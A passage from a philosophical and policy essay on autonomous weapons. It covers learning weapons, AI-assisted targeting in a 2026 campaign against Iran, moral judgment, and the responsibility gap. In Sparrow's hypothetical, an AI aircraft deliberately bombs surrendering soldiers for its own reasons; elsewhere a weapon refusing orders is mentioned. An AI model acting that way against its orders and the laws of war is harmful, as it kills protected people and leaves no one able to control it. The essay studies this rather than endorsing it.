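Weapons that go on learning after deployment would lose some of this advantage. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, writes in Homeland Security Newswire that testers certify a weapon under certain conditions at a certain time, so their certificate means less once the weapon has changed in response to what it meets in battle. An enemy could also manipulate what it learns. If fighters moved rockets in bakery vans, the weapon might learn to attack bakery vans and keep doing so after the fighters had switched to something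 else. No one has reported that the weapons used in Ukraine learn in this way, so the concern is about future systems.

### Killing without passion

Getting rid of anger would also help less if people commit atrocities without it. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz accept that rage, fear and hatred have driven soldiers to murder, but argue that defenders of autonomous weapons overlook cold, systematic killing, which includes some of the worst in history. They think autonomous weapons are more likely to accelerate that kind of killing than to prevent it.

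One of Renic and Schwarz's examples is the Second Boer War, in which British forces swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot. They measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded guerrillas, and uprooted the women and children who might have fed them. Another example is the Vietnam War, which Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who became US defence secretary, tried to manage by numbers, above all the count of enemy dead. That gave units a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could and to suspect people on weak grounds, such as wearing the loose black clothes that many Vietnamese wore. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, though they say they don't regard autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide.

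To explain how ordinary people take part in such things, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's usual inhibitions:

- *Authorisation*: someone with authority orders or approves the violence, so those who carry it out stop treating it as a moral question for themselves.
- *Routinisation*: an organisation divides the killing into small technical tasks, which leaves few moments when anyone would stop and ask whether to go on.
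- *Dehumanisation*: the victims become a category or a number, and people no longer apply to them the moral rules that protect human beings.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three. Officers will defer to a system that they don't fully understand and that seems more rational than they are. Programmers, testers and operators will each do a small part of the work. The software will represent a person as a set of measurements that either match an enemy's or don't. They think something similar has already happened with American drones, which people fly by remote control. Officials first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed, high-level terrorists, but standards fell as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

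This history refutes the idea that an army without passion would commit no atrocities. It is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would lead to more of them, because people did all of this killing themselves, and in Vietnam the pressure came from a policy they could have dropped. The drone programme is the most relevant case because the technology seems to have made killing easier to approve. But Obama's reforms suggest that leaders can notice the problem and act on it.

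The best reply comes from the philosopher Erich Riesen and predates Renic and Schwarz's article. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argues that an autonomous weapon carries out judgments people made in advance, for example about what counts as surrender or how much civilian harm is acceptable. Like Arkin, he thinks an army can require a robot to be more cautious than a soldier in danger. Riesen accepts that spreading responsibility among many people might make a drone pilot careless, but points out that it won't affect how a machine behaves. Engineers have to test whether the machine applies the human judgments reliably, because philosophical argument can't settle that question.

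Riesen is right that the machine will not become callous, but the staff who set its limits might, and they are among the people Renic and Schwarz worry about. Suppose a headquarters starts a campaign by requiring a certainty of 0.95 before a drone may attack. The drones miss some real targets, nobody at headquarters sees the dead, and after six months the staff have lowered the threshold to 0.80. The drones will apply the new threshold as consistently as the old one. Riesen's reply works for an army that sets cautious limits and has someone to prevent them from being loosened, but such an army would probably also get better results from its soldiers.

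### What rules, training and advice can do

American and allied commanders in Afghanistan tried for years to reduce civilian casualties by changing their rules, but new rules in 2005 and directives in 2007 and 2008 didn't stop the worst incidents. In May 2009, an attack in Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, made protecting Afghans a priority. Troops spent more time learning what normal life in a place looked like before they judged anything suspicious. Planners placed snipers in advance so that units would need artillery and bombs less, and instructors trained soldiers on real incidents. Lewis thinks the changes worked largely because they moved important judgments earlier, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

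Civilian casualties then fell. US and NATO forces were responsible for 39% of civilian deaths in 2008 and 9% in 2012, according to UN statistics cited in USIP's *Protecting Civilians Is a Crucial Policy for U.S. Military, Report Says*. More killing by the other side could also lower that share, but total deaths would have had to more than quadruple to explain the whole drop (39 ÷ 9 ≈ 4.3). Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* also describes a significant fall in the number of casualties while the forces grew and carried out more operations. Lewis found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in troop casualties.

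These results came without autonomous weapons, so it is hard to argue that such weapons are the only remedy for soldiers' failures. But the reforms didn't prevent the mistakes in Kunar and Uruzgan, which both happened after they began. Armies also forget what they have learned. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reported that lessons from the checkpoints of Iraq didn't seem to reach Afghanistan, and that lessons about air strikes in Afghanistan didn't reach NATO forces in Libya. It recommended in 2013 that the US military put someone in charge of the problem. In 2022, RAND found that still nobody was dedicated to it, but the Pentagon published a plan that August and then, according to Lawfare, hired about 166 people. Software does have a real advantage over an institution that has to learn the same thing in every war, because it keeps a rule once somebody has written it in.

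A machine could also advise a person instead of replacing one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, defends this option by describing his own worst decision. He made it during a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan, in August 2009. By the twentieth hour, his men had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers, who had powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

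Ramos grants that the outcome might have been different if an AI system had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions between them. But he thinks letting the machine decide would be a mistake. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, he writes, where little can confuse them. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which by reading intentions and social cues. In his view, AI only compares patterns, and more data won't give it judgment.

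His own story supports only part of this. It shows that human judgment can fail even with elite troops, good optics and several sources that agree. But he seems mainly to have lacked accurate information about who was where, which data can fix. A machine that relied on the same intercepts and sniper reports might have made the same mistake, so the benefit would have had to come from an independent source, such as the positions of his own men. A machine with that information could have warned him, and he would probably have held fire, so the case gives no reason to prefer an autonomous weapon to a good adviser.

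Analysts have suggested other uses for such advice. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, examine how armies could use AI to protect civilians, a question mostly neglected in the long debate over indiscriminate weapons. One possible use, which Lewis had raised in 2018, is to predict the indirect effects of an attack. When the coalition fighting Islamic State bombed a bridge in Raqqa, Syria, no civilian deaths were reported from the strike itself. But the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and its destruction left an estimated 200,000 people without safe water. Software that compared the target with a map of the pipes could have warned the planners, who would still have made the decision.

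A ship's crew may have only seconds to react to a supersonic missile skimming the waves, and an automatic defence can respond faster than a crew acting on advice. In Uruzgan, by contrast, the crew had three and a half hours. People can also ignore good advice or follow bad advice too readily, so advising a person would not always work as well as a reliable machine acting alone. But the argument for giving up the human decision is strongest for incoming missiles, and most of the incidents that people cite as evidence of soldiers' failures involved villages, cars and men with rifles.

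### Fewer errors, more strikes

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes and no other remedy works as well, civilians may still be worse off, depending on how the army uses it. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and hits the wrong site in 10% of them. It then buys software that halves the error rate but also finds targets faster, so it now makes 300 strikes, and the number that hit the wrong site rises from 10 to 15.

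| Strikes | Error rate | Sites wrongly hit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 300 | 3.3% | 10 |

Suppose an army halves its error rate from 10% to 5% but increases its strikes from 100 to 300. It now wrongly hits 15 sites instead of 10. Better accuracy prevents five wrong hits in the first 100 strikes, but the 200 extra strikes add ten. When the error rate halves, civilians are worse off once strikes more than double. With 300 strikes, the army would have to reduce its error rate to a third of the original to do no additional harm.

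This assumes that the extra targets are as easy to identify as the first hundred, but they may well be harder, since planners tend to start with the targets they know best. It also leaves out what the extra strikes achieve. If they shorten the war or replace an assault on a city, they could save more civilians than they kill.

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how fast an army can now strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said its start was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. The White House later claimed more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

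It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. Rudaw relays a Washington Post report that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 after it incorporated large language models. It also relays a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, who has a commercial interest in the product, that one person did in two weeks what had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. That would cut the labour required by a factor of roughly 650 to 1,300. If the figure of 5,000 is right, the software could process about fifteen times as many targets a day as American forces struck on average, so something other than its processing capacity must have limited the number of strikes.

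Mark Cancian and Chris Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the thousand targets of the first day came from a list Central Command had kept for a long time, so nobody had to find them that day. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and identifying and checking new targets took time as the old list ran out. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the first day's tempo as beyond what people could have achieved alone. That may be true of coordinating the attack, but because the targets were already listed, the first day is a poor example of AI finding a thousand targets in a day.

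On 28 February, at the start of the campaign, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Defense One (2026) infers from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check each step. That may be right, but American forces were then working through their old list, and an outdated entry could have led to the same result without any AI. The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, while journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings. Without a reliable error rate, nobody can do the calculation above for Iran.

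Cooper said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people still made the final decisions. A staff that saves several hours on a target could spend one of them looking at it again, but Cooper emphasised instead that American leaders could decide faster than the enemy. Commanders have reasons to want speed, since a missile launcher may drive away while someone takes a second look. Still, his emphasis on speed means we can't assume the time saved will go towards protecting civilians. In Afghanistan, allied forces harmed fewer civilians while carrying out more operations, after their commander had told them to make avoiding civilian harm a priority.

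### Comparing like with like

People on both sides of this debate tend to choose comparisons that favour their own position. Defenders of autonomous weapons often compare a soldier who has just seen a friend die with a machine, not yet built, that recognises surrender and holds its fire when in doubt. Riesen avoids relying on soldiers at their worst, but he defines the weapon he is defending as one that obeys the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system does. That is fair in a conditional argument, but it does not show whether such a weapon exists.

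Heller complains that critics of autonomous weapons expect too much of human soldiers. At a UN meeting in 2017, one participant worried that an autonomous weapon wouldn't notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis, who recounts this in his CNA report, thought the speaker was assuming that a soldier would notice. But in Afghanistan, American soldiers had several times killed people who seemed to be a threat and only later learned that they were mentally ill or impaired.

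A fair test would compare actual machines with actual soldiers on similar missions, with similar information and under the same rules. Lewis made a similar comparison between piloted drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan. During the period he studied, the drones caused incidents of civilian harm at ten times the rate of manned aircraft. Many people had expected them to harm fewer civilians, because drones have excellent cameras, can watch for hours and keep their pilots out of danger. Lewis attributes the higher rate to the organisation around the drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information between groups. Units had also adopted inadequate procedures because of the drones' reputation for precision. The figure applies only to that time and place, and people were flying the drones. But it shows that predicting a weapon's effects from its technical features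 can go badly wrong.

Lewis wants states to compare autonomous and other weapons in the same way. If autonomous weapons turned out to harm fewer civilians, he thinks the duty to take precautions might require armies to use them. The comparison would be hard to do well. Armies will probably use such weapons first at sea and in air defence, as Lewis recommends, and send soldiers into the towns. The machines would then have the better record even if they were worse at telling civilians from fighters. Armies would also have to publish how often they strike, since deaths can rise even when the error rate is low. And they would have to count civilian casualties from the start of a war, whereas in Afghanistan reliable figures begin in 2009, the war's eighth year.

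## Whether obeying the rules amounts to acting morally

Some philosophers would deny that a machine acted morally even if it did well in the kind of comparison Lewis proposes. "More moral" can mean at least three things. An army may wrongly kill fewer people, it may comply with the laws of war more reliably, or whoever decides to kill may do so from moral judgment, which means understanding what is at stake and acting on that understanding.

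Fewer innocent deaths, obedience to the law and moral judgment don't always go together. Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint kill four innocent drivers in a year. In three cases they had good grounds to think the car carried a bomb, so they broke no law. In the fourth, a soldier who had lost a friend that morning shot a driver he knew to be harmless, which is a war crime. A robot then takes over and kills two innocent drivers the next year. Both killings are unlawful, because its operators set its threshold so low that it fired when there was real doubt, and the law requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. Innocent deaths have halved even though unlawful killings have doubled. The change has also removed moral judgment from the decision to let a car through. The soldiers let thousands of cars through, sometimes because one of them thought about the family that might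 be inside, whereas the robot did so because a score was below a threshold.

Most defenders of autonomous weapons care about deaths and compliance with the rules. The military ethicist George Lucas, whom Heller quotes, says that unmanned systems don't need to be ethical: "We merely need them to be safe and reliable." On that view, a weapon needs moral judgment no more than a car's brakes do.

### Can anyone write moral judgment down?

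In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. They proposed two. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog post by the legal scholar John Danaher, sets out the first roughly like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules.
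2. Nobody can do that.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgment.

It becomes an objection to weapons if we add that whoever decides to kill in war should be capable of moral judgment.

For the second premise, Purves and his co-authors rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. For example, "return what you have borrowed" is a good rule, but following it seems wrong if you have borrowed an axe and its owner comes for it drunk, meaning to attack his brother. We can add an exception for that, but then someone will think of another case. This argument applies best to machines like Arkin's ethical governor, which checks each strike against a list of prohibitions.

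The first premise is weaker. Danaher points out that engineers can give a machine many sample cases and let it infer its own principles, without anyone writing them down. People probably learn much of their moral judgment from examples too. Engineers now usually build recognition software this way, though recognising a propane tank is much easier than knowing when to spare someone.

A machine that learns may also learn the wrong thing. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, imagines a robot that concludes that children in general are threats after one child throws a rock at it. The argument gives us good reason to distrust a fixed list of rules, but much less reason to think that no machine could ever exercise moral judgment.

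Some attacks may not require much judgment from the weapon. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a weapon made it. In Müller's example of a weapon released over the ocean, the commander makes most of the moral judgments before launch.

### Killing for the right reasons

The second objection would apply even to a machine that always chose the same targets as a good soldier. It goes roughly as follows:

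1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant whose death will help to stop an unjust attack.
2. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or some other way of treating a fact as a reason, and this probably requires consciousness.
3. The machines in question have no such mental states.
4. So they can't kill for the right reasons.
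5. So there is a moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill.

The first premise reflects a concern with soldiers' motives that Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace back to Augustine in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. The 2015 argument also uses two imagined soldiers. One is a racist who enlists to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group but kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys the rules and is unmoved by the harm he does. Purves and his co-authors expect us to be uneasy about sending either man to war, and think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

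Some of this unease may come from suspecting that both men will do something terrible as soon as nobody is watching. The example rules that out, but the suspicion is hard to put aside. If we were certain that the sociopath would never harm anyone the law protects, it would be less obvious what is wrong with having him on the battlefield.

Purves and his co-authors think there is a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh. They say they aren't arguing for an absolute prohibition. They even accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be morally better than one that blows up whoever steps on it, although only the mine that can tell them apart "chooses" whom to kill. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls their argument unsound, but describes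 it as making a stronger claim, that deploying these weapons is impermissible even if they decide as well as people do.

Danaher gives an example in which a soldier understands morality but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine understands nothing and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would pick 15 more wrong targets than the machine. That is a great deal of harm to accept so that whoever attacks does so for the right reasons, and most of it would fall on people who never learn what those reasons were.

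An objection based on reasons can also favour machines. Skerker and his co-authors, two of whom wrote the 2015 paper, concede that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to replace them. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that the machine is preferable even to regular troops who will probably act for the right reasons. Suppose 90 soldiers in 100 act for the right reasons and ten kill out of hatred. Preferring the machine based on motives alone means caring more about avoiding the ten bad motives than about having the 90 good ones. That needs its own argument, though people who think good motives add little when the victim dies either way will accept it more easily.

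### Robillard's reply

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that these objections rest on an incoherent idea of the weapon as a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. His *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) gives a shorter version of the argument.

Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He argues that an autonomous weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is, it can respond to moral reasons and we can blame it when it does wrong. It may also have rights, so we might wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight for us. If it isn't an agent, it has no reasons of its own. It carries out a procedure that people designed, and it makes no moral difference whether the procedure is carried out by software or by an office building full of clerks. We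 should then ask about the reasons of the people who designed the weapon and sent it out.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly thinks that machine learning only makes a weapon seem to decide for itself, because its programming still constrains it. He adds that a truly autonomous weapon could reflect on its orders and refuse them, which would make it too unpredictable for an army to use. Armies therefore have a practical reason not to build an agent that could act for the right reasons.

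Robillard's distinction between agents and non-agents may be too simple, since agency could come in degrees. A guard dog isn't a moral agent, but unlike a procedure that a clerk follows, it partly determines which intruder it bites. Still, his reply seems right about the weapons in this debate so far. A drone that matches camera images to stored patterns doesn't kill for bad or indifferent reasons, though its owners may.

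But those owners form their reasons before they know who will die. Leveringhaus separates the programmer's decision to attack enemy combatants from the machine's "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. He doesn't think the micro-choice is wrong in itself, because a mortar crew doesn't choose which enemy soldier its shell will kill either. He thinks it matters that a person at the scene can see something unexpected and change his mind. Once a weapon is operating with nobody able to intervene, no one can revise the decision to kill.

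### The naked soldier

During the Second World War, British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, saw a German soldier who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. The political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses the case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and Heller retells it. Walzer calls an enemy who is defenceless in this way a "naked soldier", whether or not he is clothed.

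The law would have allowed them to shoot him. A combatant is a lawful target at any time and place unless he is out of the fight, for instance because he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to continue. Sunbathing does not put him out of the fight. Mercy therefore goes beyond what the law requires. Leveringhaus thinks this is common in war, because killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and someone may be a lawful target without having done anything.

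The soldiers' sergeant complained that they should have killed the man, since he would now tell his friends exactly where the trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to kill prisoners or Jews, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, even if defending itself against aggression. These are real dangers, and the soldiers' comrades might have suffered from them. But the sergeant's complaint is really about scaring the man off, because he would have had nothing to report if they had left him alone.

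A commander could try to specify this mercy in advance by ordering a robot to hold fire on any lone enemy soldier who has no weapon within reach and isn't moving towards friendly troops. If its recognition software were good enough, the robot could obey, and on Robillard's view the mercy would be the commander's. But the enemy could learn the rule and send unarmed men out alone to carry messages, whereas the soldiers at Anzio could spare one man without committing themselves to spare the next. A rule that was kept secret or applied only some of the time would be harder to exploit, but a robot following it still wouldn't be responding to whatever made these soldiers hesitate over this particular man.

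### The child who scouts

Suppose a girl of about six, herding goats near a hidden patrol, radios its position to fighters. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and passing on a patrol's position for an attack generally counts. The rule has no exception for children. On the usual reading, the patrol may therefore be allowed to shoot her if it follows the other rules, though lawyers disagree about how much restraint the law requires when soldiers could stop her in some other way.

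Few soldiers would want to shoot her, and most people would say that shooting her is wrong, not just that sparing her would be kind. She can't properly understand what she is doing, and the fighters may have forced her to do it. The patrol could take the radio or move instead. A machine that complied perfectly with the law might do something morally forbidden by shooting her, whereas by shooting the naked soldier it would only fail to be generous.

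But the child's case is easier to plan for. A commander can order a robot never to fire at anyone who looks like a child, even when the law would allow it. The robot would follow the order while the patrol was in danger, but a frightened soldier might not. The rule would give fighters more reason to use children as scouts, and it would sometimes fail because the software mistook a child for a short adult. Still, anyone who can describe the girl's case can write a rule for it, so the case is weaker evidence against machines than it first appears.

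McDowell's point applies to cases that nobody has thought of. A commander could partly deal with those by setting the robot to hold fire and ask a person whenever it encounters something unusual. That would require a radio link and software that can recognise when a situation is unusual. A system that had only learned to detect people with radios might not flag the girl as unusual.

### How much good compassion does

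Heller accepts that machines feel no compassion but thinks critics exaggerate how many lives compassion saves. It can't prevent mistakes, because a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter sees no reason to pity him. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, though Lewis puts the figure for Afghanistan at about half. Much modern killing also happens at a distance, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see anyone's face.

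Heller supports his view with two further figures, but neither is conclusive. About 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy in combat. This doesn't show how often they spared someone, since a soldier who fires in ten battles may still let one enemy walk away. Heller also cites 20 places in the world where more than 1,000 civilians a year die in deliberate killings, which he takes as evidence that human cruelty outweighs compassion. But governments and armed groups organise many such killings, and they could order a machine to do the same.

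Purves and his co-authors also argue that a soldier ordered to massacre a village can refuse on moral grounds, which a machine without moral judgment can't do. Heller replies that engineers could build in a ban on attacking anyone the machine identifies as a civilian and prevent commanders from overriding it. Arkin's design, for instance, would require two people's permission to change its permanent rules. Such safeguards could stop a rogue officer but would do little against a government that controls the engineers and the two people who give permission. A government that relies on soldiers, by contrast, has to persuade or frighten thousands of people into obeying.

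So compassion probably matters less in typical mistaken killings than critics suggest. Heller's claim that stress and anger do more harm than compassion does good may also be true. But an army that wanted less stress and more compassion could have a rested person, out of danger, approve the attack, instead of choosing between a machine and an exhausted soldier.

### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks moral judgment is partly a skill, which people develop by making hard decisions and seeing the results. If machines make those decisions, soldiers will get less practice, and over time armies may have fewer people who can judge well. Elke Schwarz takes up this idea of the "de-skilled moral agent". Her paper *Silicon Valley Goes to War* opens with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that machines and people work on such different time scales that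 relying on machines for decisions in war could be disastrous. Speed makes this loss of skill worse, because someone who has two seconds to approve a target gets little practice in thinking about it.

Some of the evidence bears on this indirectly. The brigade that Warner and colleagues surveyed gave better answers after its course in battlefield ethics, but that doesn't show that soldiers' judgment gets worse without practice. Heller cites studies in which drone crews had less post-traumatic stress than troops in close combat, but post-traumatic stress doesn't measure moral skill, since a person can judge well without developing it.

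A more direct test would follow similar units for several years, with and without autonomous weapons, and assess how well their members handle difficult cases. Weapons that search for people are too new for such a study. If this skill fades, armies could try to preserve it through exercises, much as airline pilots who mostly use the autopilot still practise flying by hand. In some ways soldiers would learn less from exercises than from real decisions, but their mistakes wouldn't kill anyone.

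The loss would matter even if machines did all the shooting, because people would still have to set the machines' limits. Someone has to think of the girl with the goats before writing a rule that protects her, and an officer who has spent years on patrol among civilians is more likely to think of her than one who has only adjusted thresholds.

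## The argument that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible

Robillard thinks that if a weapon isn't a moral agent, we should judge the people who built and deployed it. But some future weapons might act so independently that blaming those people would be unfair, while blaming the weapon would still be absurd. Such a weapon could commit what looks like a war crime without anyone deserving blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong for armies to use such weapons.

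### Machines that learn

Three years earlier, Andreas Matthias had raised the same worry about machines in general in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. If a lorry's brakes fail, we blame the driver if he ignored the manual and look to the manufacturer if he followed it. Matthias argued that a machine that learns may leave nobody to hold responsible, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. One of his examples is software that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

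*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* traces the term "responsibility gap" from Matthias's work on learning machines to Sparrow's on autonomous weapons. Sparrow's argument has the same structure as Matthias's but concerns a more sophisticated machine. He says unpredictability alone doesn't make a machine autonomous, since a random machine would be unpredictable too. The weapons he has in mind act for reasons, and form and revise something like beliefs, desires and values of their own.

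### Sparrow's argument

Suppose an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. It made no targeting error and its orders weren't confused. It had reasons for what it did, though none that could justify it. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wanted revenge for other robots that the enemy had destroyed. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should charge here, and argues that there is no good answer:

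1. An army may use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, we can't fairly hold its programmers responsible for what it does.
3. We can't fairly hold the commander who sent it into battle responsible either.
4. We can't meaningfully hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. So armies may not use weapons that are this autonomous.

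Sparrow has several reasons for thinking that war requires someone to be responsible. One is respect for the enemy, which he later developed into a separate argument. He also thinks the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. And if courts couldn't identify who was responsible for war crimes, they couldn't prosecute anyone, and armies would behave worse. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are already an example.

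Programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

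The commander looks like a better candidate, since we already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unreliable. But if a weapon really does choose its target, as a shell does not, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and he would be blamed for a decision that wasn't his.

Sparrow thinks we can hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. Scrapping the aircraft would punish it only if it suffered in a way that mattered morally. We would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it if we learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. If engineers ever built a machine like that, we could blame it, but sending it to war would no longer spare anyone, because its death would matter as much as a soldier's.

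Sparrow argues that a machine could be independent enough to excuse its commander without being able to take the blame itself. He compares such machines to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that the adults who armed him don't control, but he doesn't understand those decisions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could easily reach this middle ground between tools and moral agents, and he finds it hard to imagine them getting beyond it.

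An army could decide to hold the commander responsible anyway. Sparrow replies that this would be unfair to the commander, and that holding nobody responsible would be unfair to the people the weapon kills. But he doesn't apply the argument to the weapons of 2007, which he compares to other long-range weapons that may go astray. He says a missile that merely pursues its target without further guidance raises no new ethical questions.

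### Whether every wrongful death needs someone to blame

Müller expects autonomous weapons to reduce suffering overall, but he has also replied to Sparrow without relying on that prediction. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) deny that a weapon is wrong to use just because nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes.

They start with the example of a bridge collapse. If the bridge collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But suppose a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge and people die. Nobody is to blame for those deaths, because the money needed to make the bridge strong enough to survive would have done more good elsewhere.

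Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". Governments would set this level for armed robots, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robots only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if everyone did their part and a robot still killed a civilian, possibly nobody would be to blame. Suppose the best robot anyone could build attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants, and this was morally acceptable. There would then be a gap in blame, but that alone would not be a reason to ban the robot.

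For Simpson and Müller, the important question is whether the robots distribute risk fairly. If country B sends robots to fight in country A, B's soldiers are safe, while A's civilians face the risk of malfunctions that they never agreed to. Let r₁ be the risk that A's civilians will be victims of unjust killing if B fights with human soldiers only, and r₂ the same risk if B's forces include robots. B may use the robots only if:

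- r₂ < r₁, so that the robots make A's civilians safer than human soldiers would; and
- r₂ is as low as is technologically feasible.

For example, suppose r₁ is 4 in 10,000 and r₂ is 3 in 10,000. The robots reduce the risk, but if better sensors could reduce it to 1 in 10,000, B is not permitted to use the robots without those sensors.

This isn't just a matter of minimising deaths. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and add two policies of their own, G and H:

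| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe to make everyone else safer. Under G, some people benefit more than others, but nobody is worse off. H would be fairer than G because it spreads the same number of deaths evenly. Simpson and Müller think that using robots that pass their test would be like G, with B's soldiers in the group that faces no risk, and that nothing like H is available.

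But robots could reduce the average risk and still resemble policy F. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 40 out of a million civilians, spread evenly, so that a group of 100,000 farmers would lose four. Robots would kill only 20, but 15 of them would be farmers, because the software mistakes long tools for rifles. Total deaths halve while the farmers' risk almost quadruples. Simpson and Müller think that imposing a risk on people has to be justifiable to each of them, so r₂ would have to be lower than r₁ for the farmers too, not just on average. An army would need to know a lot about its errors to be sure of that.

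The choice of r₁ also matters, since ordinary soldiers aren't the only alternative to a robot. Simpson and Müller present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledge that using robots might still be wrong if it made governments too willing to go to war.

Their argument is convincing for malfunctions, but Sparrow already accepted that some deaths are blameless accidents. It is less convincing for his own example, in which an aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. It would be strange to tell the soldiers' families that there had been an acceptable number of deliberate massacres. For machines this close to being agents, Simpson and Müller instead argue that the people who deploy them are to blame.

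### Whether the people behind the weapon can escape blame

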